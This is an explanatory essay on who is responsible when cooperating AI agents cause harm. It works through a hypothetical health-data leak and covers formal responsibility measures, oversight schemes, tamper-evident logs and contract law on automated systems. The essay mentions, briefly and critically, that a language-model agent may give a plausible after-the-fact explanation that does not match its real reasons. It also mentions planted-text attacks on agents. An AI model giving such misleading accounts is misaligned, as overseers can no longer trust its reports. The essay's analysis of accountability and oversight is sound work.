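Suppose the joint survey publishes a table of its boat trips. Under its rules, a shared file goes out once two of three agents approve it, and the agents of Northshore, Eastbay and the charter company all approve this one. None of them notices a column, copied from Eastbay's staff roster, that gives the reason for each absence. Maria Costa's entry is "dialysis". She never consented to this, so somebody should answer for it, but "Who is responsible?" can mean four different things:

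| Question | Answer in this case |
|---|---|
| Who caused the disclosure? | The three agents that approved the table, and the program that copied the column |
| Who had a duty to prevent it? | Eastbay, which had promised to keep her health data private |
| Who is accountable, and to whom? | Eastbay, to Maria Costa |
| Who is legally liable? | Whoever a court would order to compensate her |

A party can cause something without being accountable for it. *Designing for Accountable Agents* (Cranefield and Oren, 2026) repeats the example of a bus passenger who doesn't take the empty seat between two strangers. If the strangers later marry, the passenger helped cause the marriage, but nobody will demand an explanation. Conversely, Eastbay would owe Maria Costa an explanation even if a burglar had published the table.

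Accountability is the hardest of the four to define. Cranefield and Oren cite a review that found 113 different conceptions of accountability in 217 articles on non-governmental organizations.

### Is a traceable agent accountable?

In Singh's account, one party is accountable to another if the other has standing to expect certain conduct from it, so every directed norm creates an accountability. Maria Costa can demand an explanation from Eastbay because it made its promise to her, but a stranger who reads about the leak has no standing to do so.

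In Singh's example of a meeting scheduler, the person who calls a meeting is accountable to the organization for having a valid purpose, and those who accept are accountable to that person for attending. Singh lists no accountability relation for the scheduling program, which an IT operator controls.

Engineers often equate accountability with traceability, the ability to trace each action to whoever performed it. Singh gives five counterexamples:

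- Alice is a bully who breaks the rules openly, so nobody needs a trace.
- Alice gets Bob to submit a form for her, so the trace leads to Bob.
- The tracing system fails and nobody notices.
- The system works, but nobody ever contests what it recorded.
- Somebody has tampered with the system, so the traces are wrong.

The first requirement, traceability, is weaker than the others because witnesses can also identify who acted. Alice is easy to call to account because people saw her. Agents rarely act in front of witnesses, however, and if nobody can tell which agent sent a message, Northshore may be entitled to an explanation but have no one to ask. Traceability is therefore close to a practical necessity for agents, even though it isn't what accountability means.

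The example of Bob applies directly to agents, because a valid delegation chain doesn't show whose orders an agent was following.

Singh also rejects deterrence as a definition. If a rule means "comply or pay the penalty", a party that pays has satisfied the rule, and nobody has grounds for complaint. An agreement can be read as offering that choice or as forbidding the act, so the laboratories should specify which they mean. If the agreement lets Eastbay publish early for $10,000, the payment settles the matter. If it forbids early publication and sets a $10,000 fine, Northshore can still demand an explanation and a retraction after Eastbay has paid.

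Singh considers a party accountable even when there is no penalty. That is right as a definition, but it may not help Northshore much. Cranefield and Oren report a distinction between "soft" accountability, where a party has to give answers, and "hard" accountability, where others can also impose sanctions or require compensation. Soft accountability alone could fail to deter a partner who doesn't mind explaining himself.

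### How much did each agent contribute?

Three agents approved the table, and the survey's rules required only two. Each could therefore argue that its own approval made no difference. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, answer this argument with a number:

```
degree of responsibility = 1 / (k + 1)
```

Here *k* is the fewest other changes that would make the agent's act decisive. In an election that ends 11–0, five other voters would have to switch before any one vote mattered, so each voter's degree is 1/6. At 6–5, every vote for the winner is already decisive, and each has a degree of 1. For the table, the results are:

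| Votes | Changes needed (k) | Each agent that approved | An agent that refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three approvals | 1: one of the other two refuses | 1/2 | – |
| Two approvals | 0 | 1 | 0 |

These degrees add up to 1.5 in the first row and 2 in the second, so a court couldn't use them directly as shares of the damages. They also fall as more agents approve. If the survey had five agents, still required two approvals, and all five approved, each agent's degree would be 1/4, although Maria Costa would be no better off. A principal could exploit this by adding agents that approve everything.

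The degree of responsibility also depends on how much detail the model of events includes. In Chockler and Halpern's example, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's gets there first. A model that includes only the throws gives each a degree of 1/2. A model that also records which rock hit the bottle can give Suzy 1 and Billy 0. If the survey's software published the table as soon as it had two approvals, the third agent's late approval caused nothing, but only a record of the times would show this.

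Degree of responsibility ignores what an agent knew. For that, Chockler and Halpern define a *degree of blame*, the average degree of responsibility over the situations the agent thought possible, weighted by their probability. Suppose Eastbay's agent saw a 10% chance that the table contained health data. It also expected at least one other approval, and thought it equally likely that there would be one or two:

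```
blame = 0.10 × (1/2 × 1  +  1/2 × 1/2) = 0.075
```

If the agent should have opened the table and seen the column, the 10% becomes 100% and the blame rises to 0.75. Chockler and Halpern describe the same choice with a doctor whose patient dies from a drug's side effect. The blame may be zero given what the doctor actually believed, but a lawyer could argue that the doctor should have known about the risk. Somebody would have to supply the probabilities for an agent built on a language model, since the model doesn't keep a list of them.

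*Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2017) reports that, in experiments with a group game, a version of Chockler and Halpern's measure predicted how people assigned responsibility better than two simpler models did. Chockler and Halpern don't offer it as a measure of moral responsibility, because it leaves out intentions and the available alternatives.

### Who could have prevented it?

Another approach is to ask who had the power to stop the release. Naumov and Tao (2025), in *Responsibility Gap in Collective Decision Making*, count an agent as responsible if, at some point, it could have prevented the outcome whatever the others did. This makes the order of the votes important. Suppose the agents vote in turn and can see the earlier votes:

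| Northshore | Eastbay | Charter company | Who could have prevented the release? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approve | Approve | Approve | Nobody |
| Approve | Refuse | Approve | The charter company |
| Refuse | Approve | Approve | Eastbay and the charter company |

In the second row, Northshore and the charter company each have a degree of responsibility of 1. But when Northshore voted, the other two could still have outvoted it, whereas the charter company knew that its vote would decide the outcome. The power-based approach accounts for this difference.

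The first row is a *responsibility gap*, an outcome for which no single agent is responsible. Northshore couldn't have guaranteed a different outcome by refusing. Neither could Eastbay, since the charter company could still have approved. By the time the charter company voted, the table already had two approvals. A group can still be responsible, however. *Blameworthiness in Strategic Games* (2018) treats a coalition as blameworthy if its members together could have prevented the outcome, and any two of these agents could have.

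Naumov and Tao describe a dean who can decide a question alone but hands it to a committee of three that votes by majority. No committee member is ever individually responsible, but the dean always is. By the same reasoning, a survey director who could have reviewed the table but left it to three agents is responsible for the release.

A proof shows that, when everyone can see what has happened so far, a procedure has no responsibility gaps only if, at some point in every possible course of events, one agent could force either result. Two laboratories that refuse a common superior may not want to give anybody that much power.

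They could instead require all three approvals. Each agent could then have stopped the release, so all three would be responsible for it. But if the harm comes from not publishing, nobody may be responsible. In the missile-launch procedure that Naumov and Tao analyze, the president and two officers can each prevent a launch. If the president orders one and an officer doesn't turn the key, nobody is responsible for the failure, because neither officer could have guaranteed the launch. Similarly, a warning about toxic algae could go unpublished without any agent being responsible.

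Mohsen and Naumov (2026), in *Peer Oversight in Collective Decision Making*, treat overlapping responsibility as a safeguard. Their *k-oversight* requires at least *k* agents to be responsible for every harmful outcome. When *k* is two, one agent can still prevent the harm if the other is faulty or malicious. They prove that if some division of control among agents achieves *k*-oversight, then a division among only *k* agents does too, and they give a fast algorithm for finding it. However, an agent with the power to stop a release may not use it. For example, three agents that run on the same language model could all overlook the same column.

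By contrast, *Diffusion of Responsibility in Collective Decision Making* (2025) considers it a defect when several agents are responsible at once. Both views have merit, because it helps to have several agents that can stop a release, but after the release each can blame the others. The laboratories can therefore give several agents a veto and make one principal accountable to Maria Costa. Many businesses do something similar when they let several people work on a task but name one person accountable for it.

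### When nobody broke a rule

Publishing the table broke Eastbay's promise. Responsibility is harder to assign for the three answers that are harmless separately but together reveal Maria Costa's dialysis. Suppose the agents that gave them belonged to Eastbay, Northshore and the charter company, and each agent followed its policy exactly.

Each agent has a degree of responsibility of 1, because any one refusal would have protected her. Each also had the power to prevent the leak by refusing every question. Both results seem too harsh, because an agent that refuses every question is useless. *Blameworthiness in Multi-Agent Settings* (2019) comes closer to ordinary judgment by also considering what the agent believed it could change and what it would have had to give up to change it. None of the three agents had reason to think its answer was dangerous, so none deserves much blame.

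Maria Costa was still injured, so the next question is whether one of the organizations should have foreseen it. Eastbay was in the best position to see the danger because it knew that she visited a clinic and that its badge numbers identified people. If nobody could reasonably have foreseen the injury, the law may offer little help. In *Tort Liability When AI Goes Rogue*, Hawthorne asks whether negligence is an adequate basis for such cases if reasonable care can't remove the risk that agents pose to third parties.

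Without waiting for the courts, the laboratories could promise every crew member compensation for any leak of private information from the survey, whether or not anybody was at fault. That would replace a dispute about blame with a directed commitment that Maria Costa could enforce. It would also give both laboratories a reason to look for dangerous combinations before any harm occurs.

Cranefield and Oren describe a similar failure in an invented earthquake rescue. A supply robot takes a detour to let a rescue robot through and meets an obstacle that isn't on its map. It could have requested a new aerial survey, but a norm allowed this only if the map was at least a day old, and the map was two hours old. The delivery is hours late, and the wounded get much worse.

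The human operator questions the robots, finds that each had a good reason for what it did, and punishes none of them. She changes the norm, sends the supplies by air, and orders the mapping drones to postpone maintenance so they can fly more often. A few days later, several drones stop working because of the missed maintenance, and she has to answer to her own supervisor for not consulting a technician.

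Some remedies don't depend on establishing liability. Cranefield and Oren list four kinds of remedy: putting the failure right, sanctioning whoever was responsible, paying compensation, and preventing a repetition. Only sanctions require a culprit. A remedy can also cause new harm, so whoever orders one should be accountable for that harm too.

### Author, principal, operator or developer?

Behind each agent are several parties that could answer for it:

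| Party | What it controls | When holding it responsible seems unfair |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's author | The wording of the rules | The rule was sound, but the agent or monitor didn't follow it |
| The agent's principal | Whether to use the agent, for what, and with how much authority | The fault was in a model that the principal couldn't inspect |
| The operator, which runs the software | Updates, access and logs | It ran exactly what the principal had chosen |
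| The developer | The model's general behavior and known weaknesses | The principal gave the agent access it should never have had |

Whoever wrote the policy is a poor first choice to hold responsible. An employee may have written it years ago, or a language model may have drafted it, but in either case the principal decided to adopt it.

The principal is usually the best party for an outsider like Maria Costa to start with. She knows who employs her, but she may not know which company built the model. Eastbay also chose to use an agent and gains from its work. Eastbay can then seek compensation from the operator or developer if the fault was theirs.

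The main objection is that a small laboratory can't test a language model well, while the developer can fix a fault for every customer at once. That is a good reason to hold the developer responsible as well, especially for faults it knew about. PYMNTS's *Who Is Legally Responsible When an AI Agent Causes Harm?* (2026), which summarizes an analysis by the law firm Frankfurt Kurnit, describes a hiring case against the software company Workday. A US court let discrimination claims proceed on the theory that Workday's screening tool acted as an agent of the employers who used it. The vendor, as well as its customers, could therefore face direct liability.

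### Two proposals from 2026

Most research on accountability and AI treats the software as something for people to examine. Cranefield and Oren want agents to take part in the process themselves, both by giving accounts and by demanding them. They adopt three phases from research on public administration. In the trip-table case, these could be:

1. *Information.* Eastbay's agent reports what it checked before approving the table.
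2. *Debate.* Northshore's agent asks why it didn't check the column of absences, and what would have happened if it had.
3. *Judgment.* Somebody decides whether Eastbay was at fault and which remedies to apply.

The agent has to prepare before anything goes wrong. Cranefield and Oren suggest recording, for each decision, the relevant facts, the options the agent considered, its reasons for choosing one, and the result. They acknowledge that nobody knows in general how much detail is enough, and that the record may expose other parties' private data.

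The paper is a research agenda and has no working system. Its rescue story also assumes more control than the two laboratories have. The robots in the story come from several countries, but one operator supervises them all and can change their norms at will. Northshore has no such power over Eastbay's agents. An agent that uses a language model can also write a plausible explanation that doesn't match what led to its action. A record made at the time of the action is better evidence than an explanation written after the complaint.

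Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026), in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems*, start from the organizations instead. They prepared the report for the Australian government, and classify deployments by how much governance the agents have in common:

| Tier | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Singular governance | One organization governs every agent | Northshore's own agents schedule maintenance |
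| Federated governance | Several organizations share an agreed set of rules | The joint survey |
| Open environments | No central authority governs the agents | Eastbay's agent buys a sensor from an unfamiliar shop |

The report identifies who can act at each tier, which is useful because some failures arise from interactions between agents that no single organization's controls cover. When Eastbay's agent works inside the survey, Eastbay can change the agent on its own, but it needs the other members to change the two-of-three rule.

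The report excludes failures in which a human principal breaks the agreed governance. That is a reasonable limit for a study of agents, but it leaves out one of the laboratories' main worries. Eastbay's director, for example, could break the agreement by ordering an agent to publish joint results, even if the agent works perfectly.

### What can a tamper-evident log prove?

Holding agents accountable requires records that the accused party can't secretly rewrite. A common design links the entries with a *hash function*, which turns any text into a short code. Nobody can feasibly find a different text with the same code.

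```
code 1 = hash(entry 1)
code 2 = hash(code 1, entry 2)
code 3 = hash(code 2, entry 3)
```

If Eastbay changes entry 1 after the leak, all three codes change. Northshore will notice if it already has a copy of code 3. If nobody outside Eastbay has a copy, Eastbay can rewrite the whole log and calculate new codes. The laboratories should therefore exchange their latest codes often, perhaps every hour. Sharing the codes reveals almost nothing about the entries.

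| What the log can prove | What it can't prove |
|---|---|
| Nobody has changed the entries since Northshore received the code | The entries were true when Eastbay wrote them |
| The log contained these entries in this order | Eastbay recorded everything that happened |
| Somebody used the agent's key, if the entry has a signature | Who or what caused the agent to act |

The right-hand column matches several of Singh's counterexamples. A tracing system that fails silently leaves an intact log with entries missing. When Alice gets Bob to submit her form, the log correctly records Bob as the submitter, even though Alice had him do it.

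Logs kept by both parties can fill some of these gaps. If Northshore's log contains a message with a valid signature from Eastbay's agent and Eastbay's log doesn't, the omission is obvious. But comparing the logs won't reveal what happens entirely inside Eastbay, such as a researcher copying a file by hand. Even with a complete record of what happened, somebody would still have to decide whether Eastbay should have read the column.

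### Whose act is it in law?

The United Nations Commission on International Trade Law (UNCITRAL) adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting in July 2024. It is a template that countries can enact, and it covers only the making and performance of contracts. Article 7 lets the parties agree on a procedure for attributing an automated system's actions. If they have not agreed on one, the law attributes each action to "the person who uses the system for that purpose".

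The guide UNCITRAL (2025) published with the law describes such systems as tools with no independent will or legal personality. A court can identify the user by considering factors such as who deployed the system, who controlled its settings and who benefited from the action. The Ninth Circuit reasoned similarly in August, when it treated Perplexity's shopping assistant as a tool of the customer.

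Suppose Eastbay's agent offers Northshore $40,000 for an hour with the glider, when the usual price is $400. Under article 7, the offer is Eastbay's, and Eastbay can't deny this merely because it didn't expect the result. Article 8, which countries may leave out, could still rescue Eastbay. It prevents Northshore from relying on the offer if two conditions hold:

1. Eastbay couldn't reasonably have expected the offer.
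2. Northshore knew, or should have known, that Eastbay didn't expect it.

Northshore should have been suspicious of a $40,000 price, but it could probably hold Eastbay to a price of $450. According to the guide, article 8 also covers interference by third parties, which seems to include planted text. But such attacks are now so well known that Eastbay might struggle to satisfy the first condition.

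Attribution is only a first step towards liability. The model law leaves liability, and any claim Eastbay may have against the company that supplied its agent, to other rules. Under Article 10, a party doesn't escape the consequences of breaking a legal rule solely because it used an automated system, unless another law provides otherwise.

California has a similar rule for lawsuits over harm. Since January 1, 2026, *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) has barred defendants who developed, modified or used AI from arguing that the AI "autonomously caused the harm". If Maria Costa sued Eastbay there, Eastbay couldn't use the defense that its agent acted on its own. It could still argue that the agent didn't cause the harm, that the harm was unforeseeable, or that Northshore was more at fault.

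The law therefore removes one defense without making anybody automatically liable. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection warned in its legislative analysis, *AB 316* (2025), that courts may struggle to apply ideas such as foreseeability to systems that behave unpredictably. That difficulty remains because the final text still allows evidence about foreseeability.

Later developments mostly support this view. In June 2026, a German court held Google liable for its AI search summaries and rejected the defense that users can check the answers themselves (Schneier, *AI and Liability*, 2026). That case concerned published statements, so it only indirectly supports liability when an agent books or buys something. In September, the chair of the US Federal Trade Commission said that businesses can't abdicate responsibility when their agents cause trouble (PYMNTS, *FTC Chair Says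 Companies Cannot Blame AI Agents for Their Actions*, 2026).

Zweifel-Keegan writes in *A view from DC* that consumer protection liability extends to what autonomous agents do, but that criminal hacking laws may not reach as far. Several US senators have proposed civil and criminal liability for both the makers and the users of advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*, but the proposal is not yet law.

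Courts have little experience with chains of agents from different companies. Frankfurt Kurnit expects such cases to be much harder and says they haven't fully arrived. Businesses can settle some of the uncertainty by contract. Rodríguez de las Heras Ballell and Twigg-Flesner (2026) are drafting standard terms for this purpose, the *ELI Model Contractual Terms on Automated Contracting in Business Transactions*, in collaboration with UNCITRAL. The European Law Institute hasn't adopted them.

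The laboratories' contract could specify who is responsible for each agent's acts, require both laboratories to keep linked logs, and divide the cost of a leak between them. It would not bind Maria Costa, who never signed it. She could still sue whichever laboratory she had a claim against, and the laboratories could then use the contract to decide how much each should pay.
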